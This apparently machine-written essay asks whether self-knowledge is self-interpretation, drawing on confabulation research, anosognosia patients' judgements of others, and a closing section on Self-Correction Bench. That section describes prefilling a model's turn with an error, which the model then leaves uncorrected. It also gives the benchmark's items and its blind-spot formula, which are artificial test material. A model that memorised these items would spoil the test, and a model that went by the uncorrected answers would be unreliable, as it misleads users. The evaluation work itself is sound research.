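# Judging Others Better Than Oneself: What It Shows About Whether Self-Knowledge Is Self-Interpretation

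## What does it mean to say that people know their own minds by interpreting themselves?

Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own deficit after brain damage or in dementia. In a typical case, a stroke in the right half of the brain paralyses a woman's left arm. When her doctor asks whether she can lift it, she says she can, but it does not move. She may explain that the arm is tired, or insist that she has just moved it. Yet she would recognise the same paralysis in the patient in the next bed. Clinicians have described patients with this contrast, and researchers have reported something like it in language models, which sometimes correct a mistake in a user's message but leave the same mistake in their own. These are examples of a third-person advantage, which means judging an error or deficit more accurately when it is someone else's, or is presented as someone else's, than when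 it is one's own.

These are failures of metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own mental states or performance. They bear on an older dispute about self-knowledge. Most people assume they have a special way of knowing what they think, without having to work it out. A minority of philosophers and psychologists regard this as an illusion. They hold that self-knowledge is self-interpretation, meaning that people make inferences about themselves using the same abilities they use to understand others. Psychologists call these abilities mindreading, which means attributing mental states to people to explain or predict what they do.

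### Four accounts of self-knowledge

The traditional view is that people have privileged access to their own minds, a way of knowing their own states that no one else has and that most philosophers consider more secure. Descartes thought that people could not be wrong about their current thoughts or have thoughts they were unable to know about. The philosopher Peter Carruthers reports in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* that his colleagues have mostly given up both claims, accepting that people can be mistaken about their thoughts and can have unconscious ones. Nearly all of them still hold that a person knows some of her own judgements, decisions and desires with more certainty than anyone else could, and in a way that is unavailable to others even in principle. Alex Byrne points out in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that the certainty and the way of knowing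 are separate matters. Someone might judge what she believes without any evidence about her behaviour and still be wrong most of the time. Or she might depend on such evidence and still judge herself more accurately than she judges others, because she has more evidence about herself.

In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich attribute the special route to an inner monitor, a mechanism that detects a person's own mental states without interpreting behaviour or circumstances. It takes a belief as input, say that the shop is shut, and produces the further belief "I believe that the shop is shut". This is hardly more than copying, and it does not involve mindreading, the abilities people use to work out what others think. Since the monitor is separate from mindreading, brain damage could in principle destroy one and spare the other, so the account can be tested.

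Other philosophers explain self-knowledge without an inner monitor. Gareth Evans noticed that when someone asks a woman whether she believes there will be another world war, she thinks about armies and treaties, not about herself. The idea that people learn what they believe by considering the world is called transparency. Byrne turns it into a rule, roughly "if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*". The inference looks unreasonable, because the fact that whales are mammals is no evidence that anybody believes it. But the rule gives the right result even when the premise is false. A woman who mistakenly believes that Carruthers was born in Uganda, and infers "I believe that Carruthers was born in Uganda", ends with a true belief about her own mind. Richard Moran emphasizes deliberation. In his view, a person settles what she believes by making up her mind, so her answer has the authority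 of a decision rather than an observation. Carruthers uses "transparent" differently, for any access that is not interpretive, including access through an inner monitor.

The best-known forerunner of the self-interpretation view is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle held that people learn the same sorts of things about themselves as about others, by much the same methods. He counted silent speech among the evidence, and a person can listen to her own silent speech as she listens to a friend's talk. She therefore doesn't have to watch her own behaviour to learn that she is thinking about the weather. Ryle also thought that some things are easier to find out about another person than about oneself. The social psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that people infer their attitudes from what they do, as an onlooker would. In 1993 Alison Gopnik went further, mainly on evidence from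 child development, and denied that people can introspect any mental state, even perceptions. In the preface to *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers rejects her view as too strong. He also rejects the theories of the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Wegner as too weak, because those theories leave people with introspective access to many of their thoughts.

### The interpretive sensory-access theory

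Carruthers gives the most detailed modern version of self-interpretation. In an earlier paper, *How we know our own minds* (2009), he compared four accounts of how mindreading relates to metacognition and defended the only one that does not allow introspection of attitudes. An attitude, in the philosopher's sense, is any mental state whose content we can report with a that-clause, such as believing that whales are mammals or hoping that the rain will stop.

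On this theory, a single mindreading faculty produces all our knowledge of attitudes, both our own and other people's. The faculty receives only sensory information, which covers what a person sees and hears as well as mental images and inner speech. It has to interpret that information to identify any attitude, including the person's own. A process is interpretive in this sense if it draws on information about the person's circumstances, behaviour or other recent mental life, since this is what anyone must rely on when judging somebody else.

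Suppose a man hears in his head the words "I'll ring her tomorrow". He has direct access to the words, but not to a decision. He uses his mindreading faculty to infer from the words, his situation and his recent conduct that he has decided to ring her, much as he would infer a colleague's decision if the colleague had said the words aloud. The inference happens quickly and outside awareness, so it seems to him that he simply knows.

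Carruthers thinks we can know our sensory states, and some feelings, such as a present feeling of wanting or liking, without interpretation. On his account, the mindreading faculty needs the visual representation of a smile to read the intention behind it, and can use the same representation to form the judgement "I am seeing a person smiling". Byrne agrees that the faculty receives the information that someone is smiling, but he points out that many other systems in the brain receive it too, so it does not follow that mindreading supplies the further knowledge that one *sees* the smile.

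Carruthers objects to treating belief in the same outward-looking way. When a man asks himself whether whales are mammals, the answer may come as a sentence in inner speech, and he still has to get from the sentence to the belief. Or the answer may be a silent judgement, in which case some mechanism must signal to the faculty that the judgement has occurred, and that mechanism is an inner monitor. Byrne would accept that the judgement can be silent but deny that this requires a monitor. He would say that people reason from their beliefs all the time without a monitor detecting each one, and that the step from "whales are mammals" to "I believe that whales are mammals" is more reasoning of this kind.

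If people interpret themselves, they should sometimes notice that they are doing it. Carruthers explains why they don't by proposing that the mindreading faculty contains two rules: if someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it, and if she thinks she is not, she is not. These rules make it easier to understand people who talk about themselves, but they also remove a check on how people interpret their own words. When another person's words are ambiguous or might be a lie, the faculty prompts further thought, but it almost always accepts the first interpretation of one's own words.

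One philosopher who commented on Carruthers's essay questioned how self-interpretation could get started. To infer that I believe something from having said it in inner speech, I need grounds for thinking that I usually believe what I say in inner speech, and it is hard to see how I could have checked that without some other access to my beliefs. A defender could answer that people learn the connection between speech and belief from others and then apply it to themselves, or that a reliable process gives knowledge even if the person has never checked it. Both answers seem available, but the second means giving up the idea that self-knowledge needs justification in the commenter's sense.

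If the theory is right, people could still know themselves better than they know others, because they can hear their own inner speech but not other people's. But Carruthers warns that more data does not always make conclusions more reliable, and Allen and May, in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?*, doubt that the extra data can give self-knowledge the superior reliability traditionally claimed for it.

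Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, sets out six predictions that separate the theory from its rivals:

1. Nobody will attribute an attitude to themselves without some sensory cue to interpret.
2. A child who can attribute a given mental state to others can attribute it to herself, and a child who cannot do the one cannot do the other.
3. Damage to either ability will bring damage to the other, and both will depend on the same regions of the brain.
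4. Without long training, people will monitor their own attitudes rather unreliably, and will control them only by roughly behavioural means, such as repeating a list in order to remember it.
5. Cues that would mislead a person about someone else's attitudes will, in the same form, mislead her about her own.
6. Animals that can attribute a mental state to others can attribute it to themselves, and the reverse.

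The theory's predictions have a mixed record. People who carry a beeper and report their experience whenever it sounds sometimes describe a thought with no words or images in it, which counts against the first prediction. Carruthers replies that they have forgotten the fleeting cues. Researchers still dispute what autism and schizophrenia show about the third. Great apes have passed some tests of understanding that another individual has a false belief, but nobody has evidence that they recognise their own false beliefs, and this counts against the sixth. Rimkevičius concludes that the theory has a reasonable answer to every challenge so far. Having a reasonable answer is a modest standard, and several of the answers give less weight to the evidence against the theory. The fifth prediction has the most direct support.

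### Confabulation and choice blindness

In this literature, to confabulate is to give a sincere but false account of one's own thoughts or the reasons for them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used such cases to argue that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes their most famous study. Researchers in a shopping mall, pretending to run a consumer survey, asked passers-by to evaluate four identical nightgowns and four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to prefer whatever lay furthest to the right, and they preferred the right-most pair of stockings to the left-most by four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position.

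The shoppers were plainly wrong about why they chose, but it is less clear that they were wrong about anything in their own minds. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have treated the causes of a decision as the thing to introspect, when the proper object is the process of deciding, and that they have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back. A shopper who doesn't know that position swayed her may still know which pair she prefers. Evidence against privileged access to attitudes has to come from cases where people misreport the attitude itself.

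Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, came closer to this with a trick from stage magic. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a questionnaire on a clipboard, with 12 moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 participants the statements were general principles. The other 79 rated statements about current issues, such as whether the state ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime. The experimenter then asked them to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. By then a lightly glued slip of paper had come off that page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering a new version in which two of the three statements had the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared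 to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to.

Participants corrected about 47 percent of the reversed answers, a generous count that includes people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Many then argued fluently for the view they had rejected a few minutes before. The researchers use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice a switched answer. Strong opinions were affected too. The unnoticed reversals shifted people's ratings by 4.4 points on average, and even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale, people missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who described their moral opinions in general as strong did no better than the rest, although people were more likely to correct a reversal if they had rated that particular statement strongly.

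We would expect this if people infer their attitudes from the available evidence, since a questionnaire in one's own handwriting is good evidence. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), a similar study of political opinion in the United States, suggests how people might make this inference. The respondent reasons, probably without awareness, that she wrote these answers, so either they are her views or she has made several large mistakes. Participants corrected only 12 percent of the altered answers in one experiment, which again used a magic trick, and 41 percent in another, where a fault in the procedure was easier to imagine. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

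Still, choice blindness is weaker evidence against direct access than it first appears, because the participants had to compare a page with their memory of an earlier rating. A participant who changed her mind as she read the reversed statement would also have reported her new opinion correctly.

Carruthers tries to rule out the second possibility with a different set of experiments, in which people write an essay for a conclusion they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Some believe they have little choice, while others first sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Only the second group later reports weaker opposition to the fees, though their essays are no better argued. He thinks they feel bad about having freely done something harmful, and that saying they do not much mind the fees relieves the feeling. He doubts that they change their minds before they answer, because if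 the experimenter first asks how important the topic is, they call it unimportant, feel better, and then report the same opposition as before. But if they knew directly what they still believed, they would know they were lying when they said they did not much mind the fees, and that ought to make them feel worse.

Nichols, Stich and the philosopher Alvin Goldman accept that people confabulate, and conclude that people have two methods of knowing their own thoughts. Sometimes they interpret themselves, and at other times they know their thoughts directly. This seems sensible, since visual illusions do not show that nobody ever sees what is there. *Confabulation does not undermine introspection for propositional attitudes* (2019) states in its title the conclusion that these philosophers need. Carruthers replies that anyone who believes in two methods must say when each operates, and that nobody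 has done so in a way that fits the data. Many confabulations concern ordinary thoughts, in conditions where direct access should have worked if it ever does. His demand is fair, but the two-method theory is not refuted just because it is unfinished.

Fiala and Nichols, in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, offer part of what he asks for. They argue that people typically confabulate with low confidence, while alleged cases of introspection come with high confidence, so the two feel different from the inside. The original choice-blindness experiment counts against them. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly switched the faces, and asked for reasons. According to *The Psychologist*, people's explanations for choices they had made and choices they had not made did not differ in emotion, detail or confidence. Georges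 Rey has suggested instead that people in such studies feel pressure to give the experimenter a sensible answer. That may explain some of the results, but Hall and colleagues set no time limit, told participants that their opinions would not be judged, and gave them several chances in the debriefing to say that they had noticed something.

More recent work finds that people know more about how they make choices than Nisbett and Wilson allowed. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which participants chose between options that varied in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer the actual process from the choices and compared it with the participants' reports. Morris presents the results as evidence that people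 can introspect directly on how they choose. The results are certainly evidence that people can report this accurately, but accurate reports could also come from interpreting plentiful data well. The studies therefore count more against the claim that people are strangers to themselves than against Carruthers's claim that people know their own minds by interpreting themselves.

Confabulation shows that people often interpret themselves without noticing, so the feeling of knowing one's mind directly is poor evidence that one does. The further claim that people always interpret themselves is an inference to the best explanation, and Carruthers calls his conclusions provisional in his preface.

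### Knowing one's attitudes and knowing one's errors

All four accounts are mainly about a person's knowledge of her attitudes, especially her current thoughts. The same preface sets aside the kind of self-knowledge that people associate with wisdom, which is knowledge of one's character, abilities and limitations. Everyone agrees that this is hard to get, and it is common sense that a person's friend may have more of it than she does. Even a firm believer in privileged access can accept that his wife is the better judge of whether he should still be driving.

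Anosognosia and uncorrected mistakes belong largely to this second kind. The paralysed woman's doctor can see better than she can whether her arm moves, because that is a fact about her body. But she may be entirely right about her own mind when she says she believes that it moves.

The two kinds of knowledge are connected. A student who judges that she has learned a list of words is judging both her performance and the state of her memory. Rimkevičius reports Carruthers's view that she relies on cues, such as how easily the words come to mind. If that is right, some judgements of performance rest on the same sort of self-interpretation that Carruthers finds in knowledge of attitudes. An argument from the patient's denial to self-interpretation would need a similar link. It would have to give some reason to think that she fails to notice the paralysis because of a fault in the faculty by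 which she knows what she thinks, and not in the signals from her arm.

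## Do patients who miss their own deficit see the same deficit in others?

Some patients who deny their own paralysis recognise it at once in another patient, while some deny that patient's paralysis too. If a patient judges other people's limbs normally and is wrong only about her own, she has lost something she needs to judge herself but not others. If she is wrong about both, the fault may lie in abilities she uses to judge everyone, in which case her denial is not specifically a failure of self-knowledge. On the face of it, Carruthers should expect patients to be wrong about both, since he holds that we use a single faculty to judge ourselves and others.

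Most of the research is on anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which patients are unaware that one side of their body, usually the left, is paralysed. Researchers vary whether they ask about the patient's own paralysis or someone else's, and whether they ask directly ("Can you tie a knot?") or from another person's viewpoint ("Would the physiotherapist think you could tie a knot?"). They have used "third-person" both for questions about someone else and for questions from another person's viewpoint, and Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, points out that this has caused confusion. A patient might be good at judging another patient's paralysis but bad at imagining what a physiotherapist thinks of her, or the other way round.

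### Judging another person's paralysis

In 1996 Vilayanur Ramachandran and Diane Rogers-Ramachandran tested three women in their late seventies, all paralysed on the left side after strokes. Scientific American's *Mind Over Body* reports that the women said they could walk and use both hands, even when they were in front of a mirror. Each then watched another person fail to move his left arm on command. In one case this person was a healthy student pretending to be paralysed. One woman seemed surprised to be asked, and said that of course he was paralysed, because he wasn't moving his arm. The other two said without hesitation that the person they watched was fine and was moving his arm up and down.

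These two women not only overrated the stooge's abilities but also reported a movement that was not happening in front of them. Three patients are too few to show how common this is, but these two cases refute the idea that people with anosognosia always judge others correctly. In their review *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease*, Bertrand, Landeira-Fernandez and Mograbi (2016) write that patients who were unaware of their own paralysis could acknowledge the paralysis of others, but this is true of only one of these three women.

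Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, put the question to a larger group. They asked patients at an Italian rehabilitation hospital whether they could get dressed, cut meat, drive a car, hammer in a nail, close a coffee pot and so on. Ten to fifteen minutes later they asked the same questions about another hemiplegic patient, of the same sex and similar age, who was sitting in front of them in a wheelchair. Four patients were unaware only of their own limitations. Seven were unaware of the other patient's as well. (There were 12 patients in the study, and the paper puts the twelfth in neither group.)

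The four patients who were wrong only about themselves averaged 20.6 on a standard 30-point test of general mental state, and the other seven averaged 20.4, so there is no sign in the scores that the seven were more confused. The groups differed more in how far their unawareness spread. Three of the four were fully aware of their problems outside movement, such as poor memory, compared with one of the seven. With so few patients, this difference could easily be chance. But it is what we would expect if some patients had a narrow fault, confined to their own movements, and others had a broad one that affected their judgement of disability in general.

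A later experiment at the same hospital gave less support to a third-person advantage. In *Action in Self-Awareness*, D'Imperio showed seven patients 24 very short clips of a young man with left-sided paralysis about to attempt an action, such as standing up or lighting a candle. Each clip stopped before he moved. The patients said whether he could do it and how well, and as a group they rated him much as they had rated themselves. Two of the seven judged him more realistically than themselves, one did the reverse, and the other four showed no difference. This was a harder test than Ramachandran's, because the patients had to work out from the man's appearance what he could do, whereas Ramachandran's patients only had to notice that an arm had stayed still.

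Neglect of the left side of space probably does not explain D'Imperio's results. Many patients with damage to the right half of the brain also have this problem, so they might miss someone's paralysed arm because they don't look at it. But the clips showed the man from the front, which put his left arm on the viewer's right, and D'Imperio moved the screen to the right for patients with neglect.

*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (Besharati, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which compared 17 patients with anosognosia and 17 controls who were paralysed but knew it. The patients with anosognosia judged a stooge's abilities less accurately than the controls did, but the difference only approached statistical significance. Besharati's thesis gives more detail, in what appears to be an earlier analysis of the same experiment. The patients watched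 a 40-second video in which an examiner asked someone in a wheelchair to move each arm and leg, and the left arm and leg stayed limp. They then answered ten questions about what this person could do, and their answers were combined into an unawareness score between 0 and 100. The median was 24 for the patients with anosognosia and 7.5 for the controls, which the thesis reports as a significant difference.

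When the same patients answered the questions about themselves, their median was 53. So they misjudged the stooge in the video, but much less than they misjudged themselves. That looks like a third-person advantage, but the evidence differed. They had just watched the stooge try and fail to move, whereas nobody had just shown them a failure of their own. Besharati accepts that the video task and the interview are not directly comparable.

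A patient can therefore have a third-person advantage and still be a poor judge of other people. Patients with a blind spot only for themselves are much rarer. Across the studies by Ramachandran, Moro and D'Imperio, 7 of 21 patients in total judged another person's paralysis better than their own. This count is rough because the researchers used different criteria, but nobody has found that most patients with anosognosia judge other paralysed people as well as anyone else would.

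### Judging one's own paralysis from another viewpoint

Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, studied 64 stroke patients with hemiplegia, a large sample for this field. The examiner asked each patient to rate how well they could do various tasks in their present state, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as well as usual). He also asked the patients to rate how well he would do in their state. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, quote the question: "If I were in your present state, how well would I be able to" tie a knot, for example. Some patients who overrated their own ability to do two-handed tasks did not overrate the examiner's. According to Besharati, between 15 and 50 percent of the patients with anosognosia and right-sided brain damage were less aware when the question was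 about themselves.

The examiner was not paralysed, so the patient had nobody else's paralysis to judge, although this result is often cited as evidence that patients judge others better than themselves. To answer correctly, she needed to know what her own "present state" was. If she believed nothing was wrong with her arm, she should have said that the examiner would tie the knot perfectly well. She gave him a nought, so she seems to know something about her arm that she does not report when he asks about her. Marcel and colleagues call this split awareness. A sceptic could reply that she may have taken "your present state" to mean the state of someone who has had a stroke. Many patients with anosognosia accept that they have had a stroke, and general knowledge about strokes would then be enough for the right answer.

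Besharati describes a single case from 1988 that also suggests hidden knowledge. Allan House and John Hodges showed a patient with anosognosia photographs of people with and without motor disabilities. She correctly picked out the people with disabilities. When asked which person was most like her, she chose one in a wheelchair.

*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* has the clearest experiment on viewpoint. The researchers asked patients about their own abilities, either directly or from someone else's perspective. Patients with anosognosia were more aware of their paralysis when they took the other perspective, both as a group and in an analysis of individuals. In Besharati's thesis, patients were asked whether a physiotherapist, if present, would think they could move their left arm as normal, climb a ladder or shuffle cards. The median unawareness score of the patients with anosognosia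 fell from 59 with direct questions to 46 with the physiotherapist's viewpoint. The paralysed controls' median went from 8 to 5, which was not a significant change.

A fall of 13 points is meaningful, but a patient who scores 46 is still badly mistaken. She also may not have become more aware of anything. If the staff have told her many times that her arm is paralysed, she can report correctly that the physiotherapist thinks she can't move it while still believing that the physiotherapist is wrong. Marcel's question avoids this problem because the patient has to give her own opinion. So does an item that Beccherle and colleagues quote from an older questionnaire, in which the examiner tells the patient that the doctors have found some paralysis in her arm and asks whether she agrees.

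There is also some evidence from video replay: a few patients have recovered awareness of their paralysis after watching recordings of themselves.

| | Asked directly | Asked from another viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Own paralysis | Patients overrate themselves, by definition; median unawareness 59 out of 100, controls 8 (Besharati) | Median 46, controls 5 (Besharati); some patients stop overrating (Marcel and colleagues) |
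| Another person's paralysis | Two of three patients deny it (Scientific American); seven of 11 are unaware of it (Moro and colleagues); no overall difference from self-ratings (D'Imperio) | No better than when asked directly (*Awareness is in the eye of the observer*) |

The evidence is strongest in the top row. Two groups of researchers, using different questions, have found that at least some patients give better answers about their own paralysis when asked to consider it from another perspective. The evidence that patients judge other people soundly is much weaker. This weakens the case for describing anosognosia as good judgement of others combined with blindness to oneself.

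### Can patients take another person's viewpoint at all?

An earlier study seems to conflict with the experiment on viewpoint. *Mentalizing the body*, by Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, compared 15 patients with anosognosia, 15 paralysed patients without it and 15 healthy people. The anosognosic group did worse than both control groups when a task required a third-person rather than a first-person perspective. If these patients are bad at taking other people's viewpoints, it is odd that the physiotherapist's viewpoint should help them.

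Besharati's thesis describes how the tasks worked. In the spatial task, the patient sat at a table with transparent cups on a tray. She had to say how many cups were in the front row from her own position, from the experimenter's position on the opposite side, and in a picture that a camera to her right would take. In the verbal task, she listened to short stories and answered questions about what the characters thought or felt. Some stories were about "you" and others were about people unconnected with her, such as a man called Eddie.

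An analysis of individual patients showed that most of those with anosognosia had more trouble than the controls with third-person reasoning about minds, but it did not show this for the cups. The more severe a patient's anosognosia, the worse she did on the verbal task from a third-person perspective. Besharati and colleagues suggest that this difficulty contributes to anosognosia. The correlation is consistent with that, but a larger stroke could also cause both problems separately.

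One way to reconcile the results, discussed in the thesis, is that patients cannot leave their own viewpoint spontaneously but can use another when an examiner supplies it. This may be part of the answer but cannot be all of it, because the experimenter also told patients which viewpoint to take in the cups task.

The two studies made different comparisons. In the earlier study, the patients' third-person judgements were poor compared with other people's. In the later one, they were good only compared with the same patients' direct judgements of themselves, and their median of 46 was still far worse than the controls' 5. A patient may be rather bad at imagining what other people think and still judge her arm more accurately that way than by relying on her own sense of it. The physiotherapist question is probably also easier than a story about Eddie, because she may simply remember what the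 physiotherapist said.

Her weakness in thinking about other people may also explain why she does not judge the stooge very well. The two studies agree on this, and their lesion findings roughly agree too. The researchers compared the scores of patients with and without damage at each point in the brain. In the earlier study, poor third-person performance was associated with damage to the inferior and middle frontal gyri, the supramarginal gyrus and the superior temporal gyrus, and some of these areas are known for their role in thinking about other minds. The 2022 study found all of these areas except the inferior frontal gyrus, both for patients' judgements of themselves and for their judgements of the stooge. Damage to the connections between regions was more prominent when patients misjudged the stooge. This is some evidence that the two sorts of judgement have a common basis, but not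 strong evidence, because the samples are small and a stroke tends to damage neighbouring areas together.

In a further experiment, Besharati applied the story task to paralysis. In all the main stories, a character had lost the use of their left side after a stroke. The character was "you" in half the stories and someone else, such as Peter, in the other half. The 19 patients with anosognosia gave a median of 52 percent correct answers when the paralysed character was someone else and 33 percent when it was "you". The median for 19 paralysed controls was 77 percent in both cases. Fifteen of the anosognosic patients did better with stories about others, 12 of them by more than 25 percentage points, and three did better with stories about themselves.

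This experiment comes closer than the others to changing only the person. The effect appears even in fiction, where the narrator has already stated that "you" are paralysed and the patient need not detect anything. But the questions were about what the characters thought, so the experiment does not show that patients notice paralysis more readily in others. The score of 52 percent is also poor. *What I think she thinks about my paralysed body* (2024) reports on modified stories of this kind, again with 19 patients in each group. Those with anosognosia were worse than the controls at working out what people thought about paralysis. An exploratory analysis unexpectedly linked difficulty with the self-related stories to damage in the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Beccherle and colleagues conclude from this line of work that patients find it especially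 hard to think about other people's mental states when the subject is paralysis, above all the patients' own paralysis.

### A change of viewpoint or an easier admission?

Perhaps a patient knows at some level that she is paralysed, but finds it less painful to admit when the question is about the examiner. The third-person question would then change what she is willing to say without changing her judgement.

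Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a judge tells errors or deficits from cases where nothing is wrong, from the criterion, which is how much evidence she demands before she reports one. Someone who becomes readier to say "no, I can't" will admit more real disabilities, but she will also deny abilities she still has. Researchers therefore need to ask about both lost and intact abilities to tell a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion. All seven actions in Besharati's questionnaire need two hands or two legs, and the other three questions are about weakness, so a lower number always counts as better awareness. The fall from 59 to 46 could be a change in sensitivity, criterion or both. Marcel and colleagues also asked about one-handed tasks, which provide the kind of comparison needed to separate them.

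Some evidence favours the idea that patients acknowledge a deficit when it is easier to admit. Ramachandran injected a patient's paralysed arm with salt water and said it was an anaesthetic that would paralyse the arm for a few minutes. The patient then agreed that the arm was not moving. As Beccherle and colleagues describe it, the same trick did not work with the good arm. A temporary and blameless reason for the paralysis was enough for the patient to acknowledge it, without anyone asking the patient to take another viewpoint.

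An experiment in Besharati's thesis, however, gives evidence against the idea that patients hide what they know because it is painful. Patients became more aware of their paralysis after an examiner criticised their performance on an unrelated task, but not after praise. If they were hiding painful knowledge, one would expect criticism to make them more defensive. Criticism also did not seem to make them gloomier about everything, because their awareness of spatial problems did not change in the same way.

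Another test depends less on patients' willingness to admit a deficit. In the errand choice test, which Beccherle and colleagues describe, patients see pairs of drawings, one of a one-handed task such as combing one's hair and one of a two-handed task such as folding a sheet of paper. Seventy-three people with brain damage judged the complexity of the tasks as well as healthy people did, but 31 percent gave distorted answers when asked which task they themselves would find easier in their present condition. Neither answer requires patients to say that they are paralysed, so this is decent evidence that some understand what a task demands but fail to apply that to themselves. The test does not show how they would judge another disabled person.

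Individual results need particular caution because anosognosia fluctuates. Beccherle and colleagues warn that a patient may answer appropriately and be unaware again moments later, and that people who repeat an interview may learn the expected answers. If a patient recognises someone else's paralysis ten minutes after denying her own, the change may be due as much to the passage of time as to the person she is judging. Besharati varied the order of the direct questions and the physiotherapist questions, which protects the group average from this timing effect, but D'Imperio's patients always judged themselves first.

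The samples are small partly because the condition does not last. D'Imperio cites a study of 58 people with right-sided brain damage in which 38 percent had anosognosia three days after the stroke, 18 percent after a week and 5 percent after six months. Moro and colleagues tested their patients an average of 75 days after the stroke, so their cases were unusually persistent, whereas most of Besharati's patients came from acute stroke wards. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. An international group has tried out a newer set of 40 questions on 131 patients. It includes questions from a third-person perspective and should make larger comparisons possible. A statistical analysis of the answers found five main factors, including explicit awareness, implicit awareness and emotional reactions. Third-person judgement was not a separate factor, although the handful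 of third-person questions might be too few to produce one.

### Alzheimer's disease and psychosis

People with Alzheimer's disease often overestimate their own memory. In early studies, they predicted fairly accurately how well their relatives would do on a test but were wrong about themselves. But Bertrand and colleagues explain that the relatives' abilities had not declined as sharply. A woman who judges her husband and herself in the same way, by what they could do ten years ago, will be roughly right about him and wrong about herself.

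To avoid this problem, Duke and colleagues added a fictional patient with moderate cognitive impairment. People with Alzheimer's disease and their spouses saw how people of the relevant age usually do on tests of verbal memory and fluency, then estimated their own scores, each other's and the fictional patient's. The patients overrated themselves but were accurate about their spouses. Both patients and spouses overrated the fictional patient, so this mistake is not a sign of disease. Latgé-Tovar, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness*, note that the patients overrated themselves only relative to their estimates for their spouses, not relative to those for the fictional patient. The third-person advantage largely disappeared when the other person was also impaired.

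The evidence from written vignettes is more favourable. In a study that Bertrand and colleagues describe, people with dementia read short descriptions of a healthy older person, someone with early dementia and someone with advanced dementia. They correctly identified the problems and offered sensible advice. Some remarked unprompted that the description was like themselves, including some who had shown little awareness of their own condition. These vignettes match the patients' deficits better than a healthy spouse does. But judging a vignette is easier than judging someone in real life, because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts, and a reader can recognise typical dementia from general knowledge without monitoring anyone's performance.

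In another pair of experiments, people with Alzheimer's disease judged how difficult a task would be for themselves and for someone else their age. They expected others to do about as well as they did on both reaction-time and memory tasks. The researchers concluded that the patients were bad at putting themselves in someone else's position. But a patient who thinks her memory is normal for her age would give the same answer even if she were good at this.

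Latgé-Tovar and colleagues face much the same puzzle as Besharati. They suggest that people with Alzheimer's disease may be unaware of their deficits partly because they have trouble taking a third-person view, but they also cite evidence that taking one helps. They reconcile the two by arguing that an experimenter can lead patients to a viewpoint they might not reach on their own. They propose using virtual reality to test this in realistic settings.

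Similarly, Bertrand and colleagues report that patients with schizophrenia who did not recognise their own illness could still sort clinical vignettes correctly into psychiatric illness, medical illness and no illness. In another study, one group of patients with psychosis watched a video of themselves during an acute episode, while another group watched an actor playing someone with acute psychosis. Both groups became more aware of their own symptoms. If watching the actor helped the second group, these patients must have recognised something in him and applied it to themselves. But they may have been recovering from the episode anyway, which a comparison between two groups that both improved cannot rule out.

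## Do language models catch errors more readily when they are someone else's?

Language models allow an exact comparison between how they judge their own errors and someone else's, because a researcher can put an identical wrong sentence either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Researchers who study anosognosia cannot do the same, since they have no way to show a patient her own paralysis in another person's body.

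A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the model. The model then continues the text piece by piece. A researcher can therefore write the start of the model's turn, including a mistake, and have the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling.

### One mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses prefilling to compare how models respond to errors in their own turn (internal errors) and in the user's turn (external errors). In one example, the user's message contained both the question of what 1 + 1 is and the wrong answer, 3. The model told the user that 3 was wrong and explained how addition works. In the internal version, the user only asked the question, and the model had to continue a turn of its own that already contained "The answer is 3". It ended the turn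 without correcting the error.

The benchmark has three sets of questions. The first has 286 trivial ones, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 school maths problems, each with a solution into which another model, GPT-4.1, had inserted a mistake. The third has 448 harder maths problems, with mistakes that language models had really made in solving them. Tsui counted a success whenever the tested model ended with the right answer, and calculated:

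blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on internal errors ÷ accuracy on external errors)

A model that does equally well in both conditions scores 0, and a model that never recovers from an internal error scores 1. If a model does better with internal errors, its blind spot is negative.

For example, after Tsui gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, some extra training, it reached the right answer to 55.6 percent of the school maths problems when the mistake was in the user's message and 36.3 percent when the mistake was in the model's own turn. Dividing 0.363 by 0.556 gives 0.653, so the blind spot is 0.347. Before the extra training, the model's accuracy was 65.2 percent when the mistake was in the user's message and 1.9 percent when it was in the model's own turn, a blind spot of 0.971.

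The division is meant to separate ignorance from activation failure, which is failure to use an ability the model has. A model that cannot do a problem will fail in both conditions, so its ignorance should not count towards the blind spot. This works only on average, because the formula compares two totals and a model might succeed on somewhat different problems in each condition.

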